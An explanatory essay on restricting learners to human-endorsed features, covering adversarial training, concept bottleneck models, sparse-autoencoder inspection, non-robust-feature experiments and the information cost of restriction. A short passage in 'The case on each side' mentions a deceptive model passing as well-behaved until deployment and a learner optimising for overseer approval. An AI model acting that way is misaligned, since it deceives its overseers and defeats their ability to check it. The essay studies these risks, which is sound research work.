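# Should capable learners be restricted to features that humans endorse?

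## What it means to restrict a learner to human-endorsed features

A machine learner is a program that finds patterns in examples and uses them to predict answers, such as which animal a photograph shows, how badly arthritis has damaged a knee, or which of two replies a user will prefer. Ordinary training keeps whatever patterns predict well, whether or not a person could see them, name them or accept them as reasons. Researchers have developed several methods that restrict a learner to patterns people recognise and approve of, but they disagree about whether this is a good idea.

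Neural networks, for example, can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, while ophthalmologists do no better than chance. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) investigated what one such network was using. Heat maps showed which regions of the photograph affected the network's answer, but not what in those regions mattered, so the team used the maps to come up with hypotheses. They listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes and tested them on new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another new set. In male eyes, the blood vessels are longer, have more branches and nodes, and cover more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc is darker.

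The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. The Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* reports that their accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to 66 per cent. Experts can now look for part of a pattern that none of them could see before. However, other networks reach up to 97 per cent, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the specific features behind that figure as elusive.

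Doctors don't need a network to find out a patient's sex, but the same group is now investigating whether these photographs contain signs of stroke or dementia risk. If they do, a hospital would have to decide whether it wants a network that uses every feature it can find or one that uses only features a doctor can check.

### Features, ontologies and goals

A feature is any function that takes an input and returns a number. How furry the animal in a photograph looks is a feature, and so is the brightness of one pixel minus that of its neighbour. Much of the debate relies on the definition of usefulness that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They code the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature f to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least some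 positive number ρ, which means that f tends to be high when the label is +1 and low when it is −1.

How useful a feature is depends on the data. Snow helps a learner recognise wolves in any collection of photos where most of the wolves stand in snow, but it helps little in photos taken at a zoo. A learner that simply minimises its error selects features only by their usefulness, so it does not favour ears and tails over other patterns that predict equally well.

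An endorsed feature is one that people recognise and accept as a proper basis for the decision at hand. A feature can be unrecognised, or recognised but not accepted. Hardly anyone recognised the darker ring around the optic disc as a mark of male eyes until researchers looked for it. Everyone recognises gender in a biography, but most people would reject it as a way of telling nurses from professors. People therefore endorse a feature for a particular decision, and can reject the same feature for another.

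An ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories that an agent uses to represent the world. Two agents can use the same word but have different ontologies. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both talk about "motion". The Aristotelian means changes of quality, while the Newtonian means the mechanics of projectiles.

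A goal is the standard by which a system ranks outcomes and chooses actions, and it has to be about things in some ontology. A machine can't follow the goal "keep the patient healthy" unless something inside it corresponds to the patient and to health. A program that only sorts photographs has a decision rule rather than a goal in this sense. The same difficulty arises for the rule on a smaller scale, because the training data show which answers were right but not why.

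### Three ways of drawing the endorsed set

Nobody can write down every feature that people would endorse, so each method of restriction works with a stand-in.

Adversarial training uses changes too small for people to notice. If a change to a photograph is invisible to a person, any feature that the change destroys cannot be one the person was relying on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the method as one formula:

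min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, L for its error, and S for the set of permitted changes δ to the input x. A common limit is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. The inner part searches for the worst permitted change. It starts near the original photograph, finds which direction of change in each pixel increases the error, takes a small step that way, brings the result back within the limit, and repeats. The outer part then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered photograph, keeping the original label.

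Suppose a patch is on average 0.01 brighter in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search may change each pixel by up to 0.03. Darkening the patch in a cat photograph by the full amount makes it darker than in a typical dog photograph. A model that relies on the patch then misclassifies the cat, so training pushes the model toward more robust features. The patch is a non-robust feature, meaning that it helps classify unaltered photographs, but an unnoticeable change can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. Which features count as non-robust depends on S, the set of changes the search may make. Mądry and colleagues chose S to approximate what people perceive as similar, and they leave fuller notions of similarity to later research.

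In a concept bottleneck model, people instead list the concepts they consider relevant, and the model must estimate each one before it answers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to tell 200 bird species apart. A network g turns the image x into one number per concept, and a smaller function f turns those numbers into the answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the image affects the answer only through the concept values. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is really a flaw in the image can correct that one value, and f then recomputes the grade.

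Builders can train the two parts in several ways:

- independently, with f learning from the true concept values;
- in sequence, with f learning from g's estimates;
- jointly, on the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

The number λ sets how strict the joint version is. As it falls towards zero, the model turns back into an ordinary network.

The early lists came from data that people had annotated by hand. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes two cheaper sources. Language models can propose attributes from the class names, and software can extract recurring visual elements from the images. A list written by a language model has only indirect human endorsement unless somebody reads it.

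With inspection, the learner first trains freely, and people then review the features it uses and remove the ones they reject. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a classifier that sorts biographies by profession. The candidate features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a network's internal activity as a sum of a few components from a large set. The researchers estimate how much the classifier's answers would change without each component. A person then reads the passages in which the influential components are most active and deletes any components they judge unrelated to profession. Retraining afterwards is optional. In the demonstration, there were 67 components to review, few enough to examine one at a time.

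The training biographies in that demonstration covered only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the labels exactly as well as profession did. A person could tell the two signals apart, but not from accuracy on those data. Marks and colleagues hold as a principle that an unintended signal is a problem because it is unintended, however well it predicts.

Inspecting a learner's features can also add to the set that humans endorse, as it did with the retina. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes the same process in chess, where four leading grandmasters studied concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) describes a hybrid approach, in which the concepts come from a trained network and people name each one by looking at the images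 that activate it most.

These methods admit different features. No imperceptible change to a photograph can remove the snow behind a wolf, so adversarial training has no reason to discourage a classifier from using the snow and may even encourage it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain that when the limit applies to the combined size of all the changes, an attack on a classifier that uses both the animal and the background must divide the allowed change between them, which makes the classifier somewhat harder to fool. "Snow" is also a named concept, so a careless list of concepts could include it. Someone who knows the photograph is supposed to be about the animal would have to remove it.

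Retinal vessels, by contrast, contain signs of a patient's sex that a model can learn, but an ophthalmologist asked to list those signs in 2020 probably could not have named any. Even when a concept is named, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) argues that a model's value for it need not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. The value for "wing colour" could then depend on the kind of faint pattern that adversarial training is meant to remove.

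### What the restriction applies to

In a system that manages diabetes treatment, for example, a restriction can apply to the predictive model, the goal the system pursues, or the report it gives to people.

If the restriction applies to the predictor, the system may forecast who will lose their sight only from signs that doctors know and accept. If it applies to the goal, the forecasts may use any features, but people state the goal in their own terms, such as "patients keep their sight". The difficulty then lies in finding what "sight" corresponds to in the system's representation of the world, a problem called ontology identification. If the restriction applies to the report, the system may predict and plan with any features, but it must truthfully report what it has learned to the staff in words they understand. Researchers call the problem of training a system to do this eliciting latent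 knowledge (ELK).

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing restrictions on a system's predictor, its report and its goal. Adversarial training, concept bottlenecks and inspection all act on the predictor. A bottleneck also restricts the report, because its concept values serve as an explanation. None of these methods constrains a goal in the examples above, because those systems classify images and texts and have no goals. Critics who cite a bottleneck model's accuracy as a reason not to state goals in human terms therefore need a further argument, as do advocates who cite the danger of an unknown goal as a reason to restrict a program that grades knee X-rays.

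### The case on each side

The objection to this restriction has two parts, and either problem could occur without the other. First, if the patterns people cannot see are real information, a learner that discards them will predict worse. Margeloiu notes that a short list of expert concepts may not cover what an image contains. Second, Ilyas and colleagues object that an explanation edited to suit human expectations hides features that the model uses.

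The other part is error inherited from human concepts, which have often been wrong. As Rane and colleagues point out, "atom" comes from a Greek word for indivisible and "planet" from one for wanderer. A learner restricted to either concept in its original sense would have inherited the mistake and been poorly equipped to discover it. Some human error, however, is in the labels rather than the features, and lifting the restriction would not remove it. In the knee data, for example, radiologists supplied the final grade as well as the concepts, so their errors in the grade would remain.

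The case for restriction starts from the fact that training data cannot always distinguish the solution people want from others. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues observe in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* that solutions that perform about equally well in training may behave differently in new conditions, so a deceptive model could pass for a well-behaved one until people put it to use. Marks and colleagues relay a related worry about language models that learn from human ratings. "Do what is desirable" and "do what the overseer approves of" can fit the same ratings equally well, and more ratings of the same kind will not distinguish them.

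Learning theorists call the set of goals that fit all the training data a version space. Restricting the learner's features removes goals from this set. For example, a classifier with no access to gender cannot have learned to sort by gender. The hope is to remove enough goals that the training data, together with what people know about the learner, leave only one, making the goal identifiable. The restriction has to allow only concepts that people accept as the basis for the particular decision, because a rule that allowed any human concept would also allow the overseer's approval, which is itself an ordinary human concept.

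Rane and colleagues argue that people and machines need shared concepts before they can usefully discuss shared values. A young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one containing the same amount will struggle to agree on a fair division with an adult who understands volume. The example can also be used to argue against restricting machines to human concepts. If people are the ones missing a concept, a machine that must use theirs will also divide the juice unfairly.

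Neither side has to apply its view to every use. Rane and colleagues grant that a solution no human would have produced, like the famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, may be just what people want when they are trying to discover something new, though they do not want such solutions from a self-driving car.

### The questions the decision turns on

The order matters here, because an early answer can make a later question pointless.

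1. Do the excluded features carry real information? If they are flukes of a dataset, the restriction costs nothing.
2. If they are real, how much accuracy does the restriction cost?
3. Where are the human concepts wrong or missing, so that the learner inherits a mistake?
4. How far does the restriction narrow the goals that fit the training data? A loss of accuracy buys little if a great many goals remain.
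5. Does the restriction hold? A model can keep to a list of concepts on paper and still pass extra information through their values, which researchers call leakage.
6. Could people state only the goal in human concepts and leave the predictor free?
7. Could they leave the learner unrestricted and train it to report what it knows?

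## Testing whether the excluded features carry real information

Most of the evidence on whether the excluded features carry real information comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of these alterations work by flipping patterns that predict the label, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as a defect in the networks. The team ran two experiments to test the idea.

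### Usefulness before and after an attack

Besides usefulness, the average of y·f(x), Ilyas and colleagues define a stricter measure, which applies after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

E[ min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ) ]

If this average is still at least some positive number γ, the feature is robustly useful. A useful but non-robust feature has a clearly positive average before the attack and a negative one after it.

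The example patch is on average 0.01 brighter in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. Measured from the midpoint, its brightness f averages +0.005 for cats (y = +1) and −0.005 for dogs (y = −1), so y·f averages 0.005. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.03 can lower that average to −0.025 by darkening the patch in every cat photograph and brightening it in every dog photograph. Rescaling the feature to variance one changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.

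The online journal Distill published several comments on the paper in August 2019, along with the team's answers. In one comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) shows that an attack lowers the usefulness of any feature that is a weighted sum of pixels by ε‖a‖/σ, where ε is the maximum size of the change, ‖a‖ is the overall size of the weights, and σ is how much the feature normally varies from image to image. The fragile features are therefore those that hardly vary between natural images, which may be partly why people don't notice them.

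### Taking the fragile features out of the training images

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a training set without non-robust features. They summarized each photograph by the activity in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the output. For each training photograph x, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until its summary nearly matched that of x, then gave it x's label. The starting photograph was unrelated to that label, so any feature the network ignored should be useless for predicting labels in the new set.

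They trained a new network on these "robustified" images, without attacks during training, and tested it on the original photographs. As a control, they built another set of images in the same way from the summaries of an ordinary network. The results below are for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The attack sizes measure the combined change to all pixels.

| Training images and method | Unaltered test photographs | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
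|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the changed images produced a much more robust network, so the training method alone can't explain the weakness. The control images mostly look like the unrelated photographs they started from, yet a network trained on them classified nearly 88 per cent of the real test photographs correctly.

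However, the robustified set does not cleanly separate the two kinds of feature. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested the networks with a stronger attack, which could change every pixel by 8/255. The adversarially trained network still classified 61.6 per cent of the images correctly, but the network trained on robustified images classified only 2.0 per cent correctly. They attribute this to robust features being partly made up of useful fragile ones, which ordinary training picks up again. The robust network is also only a stand-in for human perception, and the experiment does not test whether such networks sort images as people do.

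### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The other experiment tests the fragile features directly, by making them the only part of the data that could help.

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t.
3. Alter the image slightly, until the classifier answers t.
4. Label the altered image t.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images, and test it on the original test photographs with their true labels.

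To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues made one version with random labels and another with deterministic labels. In the deterministic version, every image of a class gets the label of the next class on the list, so in CIFAR-10 every cat is labeled "deer". They also made both versions from a restricted form of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with its animal classes combined into nine groups.

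| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, deterministic relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers score far higher on unaltered photographs, so the alterations must contain information that also helps to recognise real cats and deer. If an attack only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, a second classifier could learn that quirk, but doing so would not improve its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

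Deterministic relabelling gives lower scores than random relabelling but stronger evidence. With random labels, the visible content of an image doesn't predict its label, so a learner has little to use except the faint alterations. With deterministic labels, the visible content reliably predicts the wrong answer. Every training image labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a learner that relied on shape would do very well in training, then call the cats in the test set deer and score close to zero on the true labels. The actual classifier gave the true label 43.7 per cent of the time and the shifted label only 16.2 per cent of the time, so it had learned more from the alterations than from the visible content.

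Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in step 1. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answer, so these changes should add few predictive fragile features to the images. The new classifier gave the true label 5.8 per cent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time, as a learner would if it could use only the shapes.

Random relabelling can leave robust features slightly correlated with the assigned labels, whereas deterministic relabelling reverses the correlation. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. After random relabelling, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats, which the attack moves up to 1.1, and half are dogs, which it moves up to −0.9. Their average is +0.1, so the feature points slightly towards the assigned label, and a learner can use it. Under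 deterministic relabelling, every cat is labelled "dog" but still scores 0.9 after the attack, so the feature points strongly away from the assigned label.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this matters. He trained a linear classifier on only ten simple, provably robust features and tested it on CIFAR-10. It scored 23.5 per cent after random relabelling, well above chance, and 6.81 per cent after deterministic relabelling, which is below chance. He calls the first figure a weak lower bound, because a more complex classifier might find more leakage. Robust features could therefore explain a good part of the 63.3 per cent accuracy from random relabelling, but not the 43.7 per cent from deterministic relabelling. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that concern about such leakage was one of their main reasons for creating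 the deterministic set.

The basic result has held up. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0 per cent accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4 per cent with deterministic relabelling. The original classifiers also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, scoring 55 and 44 per cent, so their accuracy was not simply a result of researchers tuning their methods to the same test set for years.

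Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the result to medicine in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, running the random version of the test on five sets of medical images. Classifiers trained only on the altered images scored 59.24 per cent on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11 per cent, and 81.62 per cent on detecting pneumonia, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Leakage may account for some of this accuracy, because the researchers used only random labels.

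### Attacks that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples contain no useful information. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed such examples deliberately. An ordinary attack changes the image in whatever direction makes one network more likely to give the wrong answer. Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and gave the attack a second objective of keeping those ten correct. The attacker then can't use patterns that all the networks rely on and has to find a weakness specific to the target.

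These attacks fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as ordinary ones. When Nakkiran tried them on a newly trained network, only 0.8 per cent produced the intended wrong answer, against 52.1 per cent for ordinary attacks. He then repeated the deterministic relabelling experiment. A new network trained on his altered images learned only the shapes, giving the true label for 2.5 per cent of the test photographs and the shifted label for 75.9 per cent.

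Engstrom and colleagues accept that such attacks exist, and say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that repairing a network's quirks therefore will not remove the problem. They also think Nakkiran's result supports their case, because the attacks that didn't transfer to other networks were the same ones that failed to teach a network useful features when it was trained on them.

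The team takes the 43.7 against 16.2 per cent as a sign that networks can rely more on fragile features than on visible ones, but Nakkiran's figures limit that claim. In Nakkiran's comparison run with ordinary attacks, where each pixel could change by 8/255, the new network gave the true label 23.7 per cent of the time and the shifted label 40.4 per cent of the time. The fragile features were still informative, but the network relied more on the visible ones. Which kind a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and the details of training.

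Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the uninformative attacks are by checking whether an attack on one network also changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting values. When the attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255, about 64 per cent of the successful attacks barely affected the other four. The share was about 40 per cent at 3/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. This suggests that very small attacks mostly exploit quirks of a single network, while somewhat larger ones mostly exploit patterns the networks share. Adversarial training gives some protection against both, and it loses no information when it removes a quirk.

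A network can develop a quirk even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. The network was robust after a single pass through its 10,000 training examples. Once it had memorised nearly all of them, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image.

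Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a second feature that matches it on every natural image and differs only on altered ones. This second feature is useful but fragile, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Goh found a related flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that also meets it, although all of that feature's information comes from the robust part.

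Both objections are correct, and Engstrom and colleagues largely concede Goh's. They answer that the experiment is a stricter test than the definition. If the fragile features were mixtures of Goh's kind, an attack would flip only the useless part. The useful part would then point to the wrong label throughout the deterministic set, and a network that learned from it would fail on real photographs. Since the networks succeeded, the attacks must have flipped something informative. A builder therefore has to run the experiment to establish that excluded features matter, because showing that they fit the definition isn't enough.

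### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that fragile features help a network that learns from labels, but doubt that this makes the features real. A network will learn to use even a meaningless mark if an attacker stamps it on every training picture of a cat. They argue that truly useful features should help under many methods of learning.

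They took images built like the control set above, whose visible content has nothing to do with their labels, and trained networks on them in four ways. One learned from labels as usual. The other three were self-supervised, meaning that they learned from the images without labels:

- contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give similar summaries to two altered copies of the same image;
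- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, in which it removes noise that the researchers have added.

The team then trained a linear classifier on top of each network's summaries. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with natural images, and used the lowest of the four results as the feature's score. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. With labels alone, the two kinds had looked almost equally good in the original study, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even with the same design.

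The main finding of the relabelling experiment is that the fragile features help a model recognise ordinary photographs. This weakens the comparison with a stamped mark, which an attacker adds to the training pictures. Ordinary photographs of cats don't contain the mark, so learning it doesn't help a model recognise them.

The self-supervised result may also be partly due to how the images were made. Each one looks like a random photograph, with a faint pattern that matches the label. Representing the visible photograph helps a network fill in missing patches, but representing the pattern hardly helps, because the network is trained without labels. Its failure shows that the pattern is faint and specialised, but the pattern could still be informative about the label.

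What "real" should mean depends on what the restriction is supposed to protect. If the question is whether a restricted classifier will make more mistakes on new images from the same source, a feature is real when it predicts the label on such images, as many fragile features do. Li and colleagues ask for something closer to knowledge of the world, a pattern worth having whatever the task. The longer blood vessels in male eyes fit that description better, since people found them in new photographs and could teach doctors about them.

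A hospital that changes its scanner needs features that keep predicting the same label when the images look slightly different. Fragile features often fail this test. Mouton and colleagues tried their classifiers on blurred, noisy and compressed versions of the medical images. The accuracy of those that had learned only from fragile features mostly dropped to just above chance, though they still did well on pneumonia. These distortions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues point out that images from another hospital would be a better test.

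Even on clean images, a feature that helps on average can mislead in a particular case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0 per cent of them, and the adversarially trained network alone on 4.3 per cent. When the researchers filtered the finest detail out of the photographs that only the adversarially trained network had got right, the ordinary network classified 31.8 per cent of them correctly, which suggests that fine patterns had misled it.

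Some of that recovery would happen anyway, because a network can only improve on images chosen because it got them wrong. The group is also unstable. Cropping 2 per cent from the edges moved 738 of its 2,140 photographs out and 873 others in, and the groups for networks of different designs had few photographs in common. Still, more than twice as many photographs depended on the ordinary network as on the robust one. In this comparison, the features that the ordinary network uses freely help more than they hurt. How much accuracy a restriction loses overall has to be measured directly.

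### Crowded representations

None of this explains what happens inside a network during an attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A layer with 20 units has only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can store 100 features if their directions overlap a little and few are active at once. The drawback is interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

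On a normal image, few features are active and the interference is small. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly. If 200 features each overlap the direction for "dog" by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the "dog" signal, perhaps as much as a real dog would.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in a small artificial network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. The rarer they made each feature, the more features the network packed into those units, which is called superposition, and, on the whole, the easier it was to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders. These reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which is consistent with less superposition.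 When a network was attacked, the number of active components in its last part rose from about 126 to 351.

If this account is right, the pattern an attacker adds could be a bundle of unrelated features that happen to share space with "dog", rather than a faint sign of a dog. It would then be unclear why the pattern teaches a new network to recognise real dogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the bundles combine useful parts of the network, but their experiments do not test this.

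In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial tasks. Correlations in the data determined which features overlapped, so networks that learned from similar data developed similar overlaps. As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5 to 98 per cent. An overlap that many networks share can therefore reflect a regularity in the data. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that this overlap, called superposition, is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause, and they present it as an addition to earlier explanations.

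Ilyas and colleagues treat transfer between networks as evidence that the networks have learned the same predictive feature. But if similar crowding can also produce transfer, transfer alone does not show that the pattern predicts anything.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts using the same kind of artificial network. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 to represent robust features, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 faint features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training makes the network less crowded because it discards the non-robust features, leaving fewer to store.

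The match is exact, but the set-up makes it likely. An attack could be as large as 10 per cent of the average input, or about 1 under Elimadi's settings, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so no network could reconstruct such a feature reliably under attack. Elimadi also left out levels of rarity at which he expected the contrast to disappear. The network only has to copy its input, so there are no labels, and "non-robust" just means faint.

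Toy models like these can show that a mechanism is possible and what it does in isolation, but not how much of a real network's weakness comes from it or how much information the fragile patterns in real photographs contain, because the researcher decides what the data contain. Elimadi's result still bears on the case for restriction, because all 70 lost features were genuine parts of the input. Adversarial training removed them because they were faint, and it would treat a faint but true sign of disease the same way.

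### Tests to run on a new dataset

Anyone considering a restriction can test the excluded features directly. Results from CIFAR-10 aren't enough to determine what the restriction would remove from a hospital's own scans.

The most informative test is to retrain on the suspect features alone. For non-robust features, that means following the five steps above with deterministic relabelling, then scoring the new classifier against both the true labels and the shifted ones. A score well above guessing on the true labels is hard to explain unless the non-robust features carry information. A low score on the true labels and a high score on the shifted ones means the classifier learned only the visible content. The non-robust features might still be informative, because strong visible features can keep the classifier from learning them, so the random version is worth running too, with Goh's method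 to check it for leakage.

A useful control is to repeat the procedure with an adversarially trained network in the first step, which shows what scores to expect when the alterations carry little information. The new classifier should start from scratch, as in the study by Mouton and colleagues, because a pretrained network already contains features from other data. The true test labels should not influence when training stops, so Ilyas and colleagues reported the score at the end of training, even where an earlier score was better.

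A concept list excludes much more than faint patterns, so it needs a different version of the test. With the knee X-rays, for example, a builder could take patients with the same values for all ten clinical findings and train a network to predict the radiologist's grade from the image. If the network beats guessing on new patients, the images contain something relevant that the list leaves out. It may be a sign of arthritis, or it may reflect a habit of the radiologist who graded the image.

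The next test is whether attacks transfer to other models. The builder trains several networks with different random starting values, and preferably different designs, then attacks one and counts how many of the others give the same wrong answer. Nakkiran's modified attack provides an example of a pure quirk on the same data. Attacks that don't transfer suggest that a restriction would mostly remove quirks and lose little useful information. Attacks that do transfer are a reason to look at the retraining result, since similar crowding could also explain them.

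The last test is whether the features remain useful when the task or training method changes. The builder can train self-supervised networks on the altered images, as Li and colleagues did, or check whether a classifier that learned only from the suspect features still works on images from another clinic or for a related diagnosis. Testing on another clinic's images matters most if the system will be used there. A feature can pass the retraining test and fail this one, as most of the fragile medical features did on distorted images. In that case, the restriction will probably lower accuracy on images from the original scanner and may raise it on images from a different one.

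## Measuring how much accuracy the restriction costs

Information theory gives exactly how much predictive performance the best possible model would lose if informative features were excluded. Trained models always fall short of the best possible one, and in experiments the effect of the restriction has ranged from a large loss of accuracy to a small gain.

### The information that the concepts leave out

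The exact result concerns log-loss, which scores a model on the probability it gives to the correct answer. If that probability is q, the log-loss is −log₂ q bits. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 80 per cent scores 0.32 bits, and one that gives it 20 per cent scores 2.32 bits. Lower scores are better, and log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Let X be the input, such as a knee X-ray, and Y the correct answer, here the arthritis grade. Let C be the concept values, which some fixed procedure computes from X. A model that may use all of X does best by reporting the true probability of each grade given the X-ray. Its average log-loss is then H(Y|X), the conditional entropy of Y given X, which measures how uncertain the grade remains to someone who has the X-ray. A model that may use only C can do no better than H(Y|C). The restriction therefore raises the best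 achievable log-loss by

H(Y|C) − H(Y|X).

Anyone who has X can work out C, so adding C to X changes nothing, and H(Y|X) = H(Y|X, C). Substituting this gives

H(Y|C) − H(Y|X, C) = I(Y; X|C).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between Y and X given C. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines this as the information two quantities still share after someone has observed a third. In the knee example, it is what a person who already had the ten clinical findings could still learn about the grade from the X-ray. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves the matching result for one feature at a time, showing that one more feature lowers an ideal predictor's expected log-loss by exactly this quantity.

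Restricting a learner to endorsed concepts can't raise the best accuracy it could reach. It doesn't lower that accuracy if the rest of the input doesn't help predict the answer once the concept values are known. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) calls this condition sufficiency. A sufficient list of concepts can leave out almost everything in an image. For example, the number of sides is enough to tell triangles from squares.

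A builder can estimate the cost by training one model with the restriction and one without, then comparing their log-loss on new data. Neither will be ideal, so let e_C be the restricted model's log-loss minus H(Y|C), and e_X the unrestricted model's log-loss minus H(Y|X). Then

measured gap = I(Y; X|C) + e_C − e_X.

A restricted model that often predicts its concepts incorrectly has a large e_C, which makes the restriction appear to reduce accuracy more than the omitted information alone would. An unrestricted model trained on too little data has a large e_X, which makes the restriction appear to reduce accuracy only slightly, or even improve it. A negative e_C would mean that the restricted model beats the best score its concepts allow, which is a sign of leakage.

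### An invented example

Suppose a label is +1 or −1 equally often. One endorsed feature matches the label 80 per cent of the time, and three unendorsed features each match it 70 per cent of the time. The four features' errors are independent given the label. A model restricted to the endorsed feature is right 80 per cent of the time.

An unrestricted model can weigh all four. In the best combination, a feature that is right 80 per cent of the time has a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Three unendorsed features that agree have a combined weight of 2.54, enough to overrule the endorsed one. If only two oppose it, the third cancels one of them, and the remaining 0.85 is too little. The best rule is therefore to follow the endorsed feature unless all three others disagree with it. This rule is right in two situations:

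- The endorsed feature is right, and so is at least one of the others: 0.8 × (1 − 0.3³) = 0.778.
- The endorsed feature is wrong, and the other three are all right: 0.2 × 0.7³ = 0.069.

Together these give 84.7 per cent, so the restriction lowers accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. The best achievable log-loss rises from 0.517 to 0.722 bits, and the difference, about 0.205 bits, is I(Y; X|C).

The two measures can give different results. With only one unendorsed feature, the best rule would never overrule the endorsed feature, so the restriction would not reduce accuracy. The model would still lose 0.077 bits, because the unendorsed feature helps it judge how confident to be. That confidence matters to a doctor who orders a second test whenever the model is unsure.

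If an adversary makes all three unendorsed features point to the wrong answer, they outweigh the endorsed feature even when it is right. The combination's accuracy then falls to 0 per cent, while the restricted rule's stays at 80 per cent. The restricted rule would be more accurate overall if such attacks affected more than about 5.5 per cent of cases.

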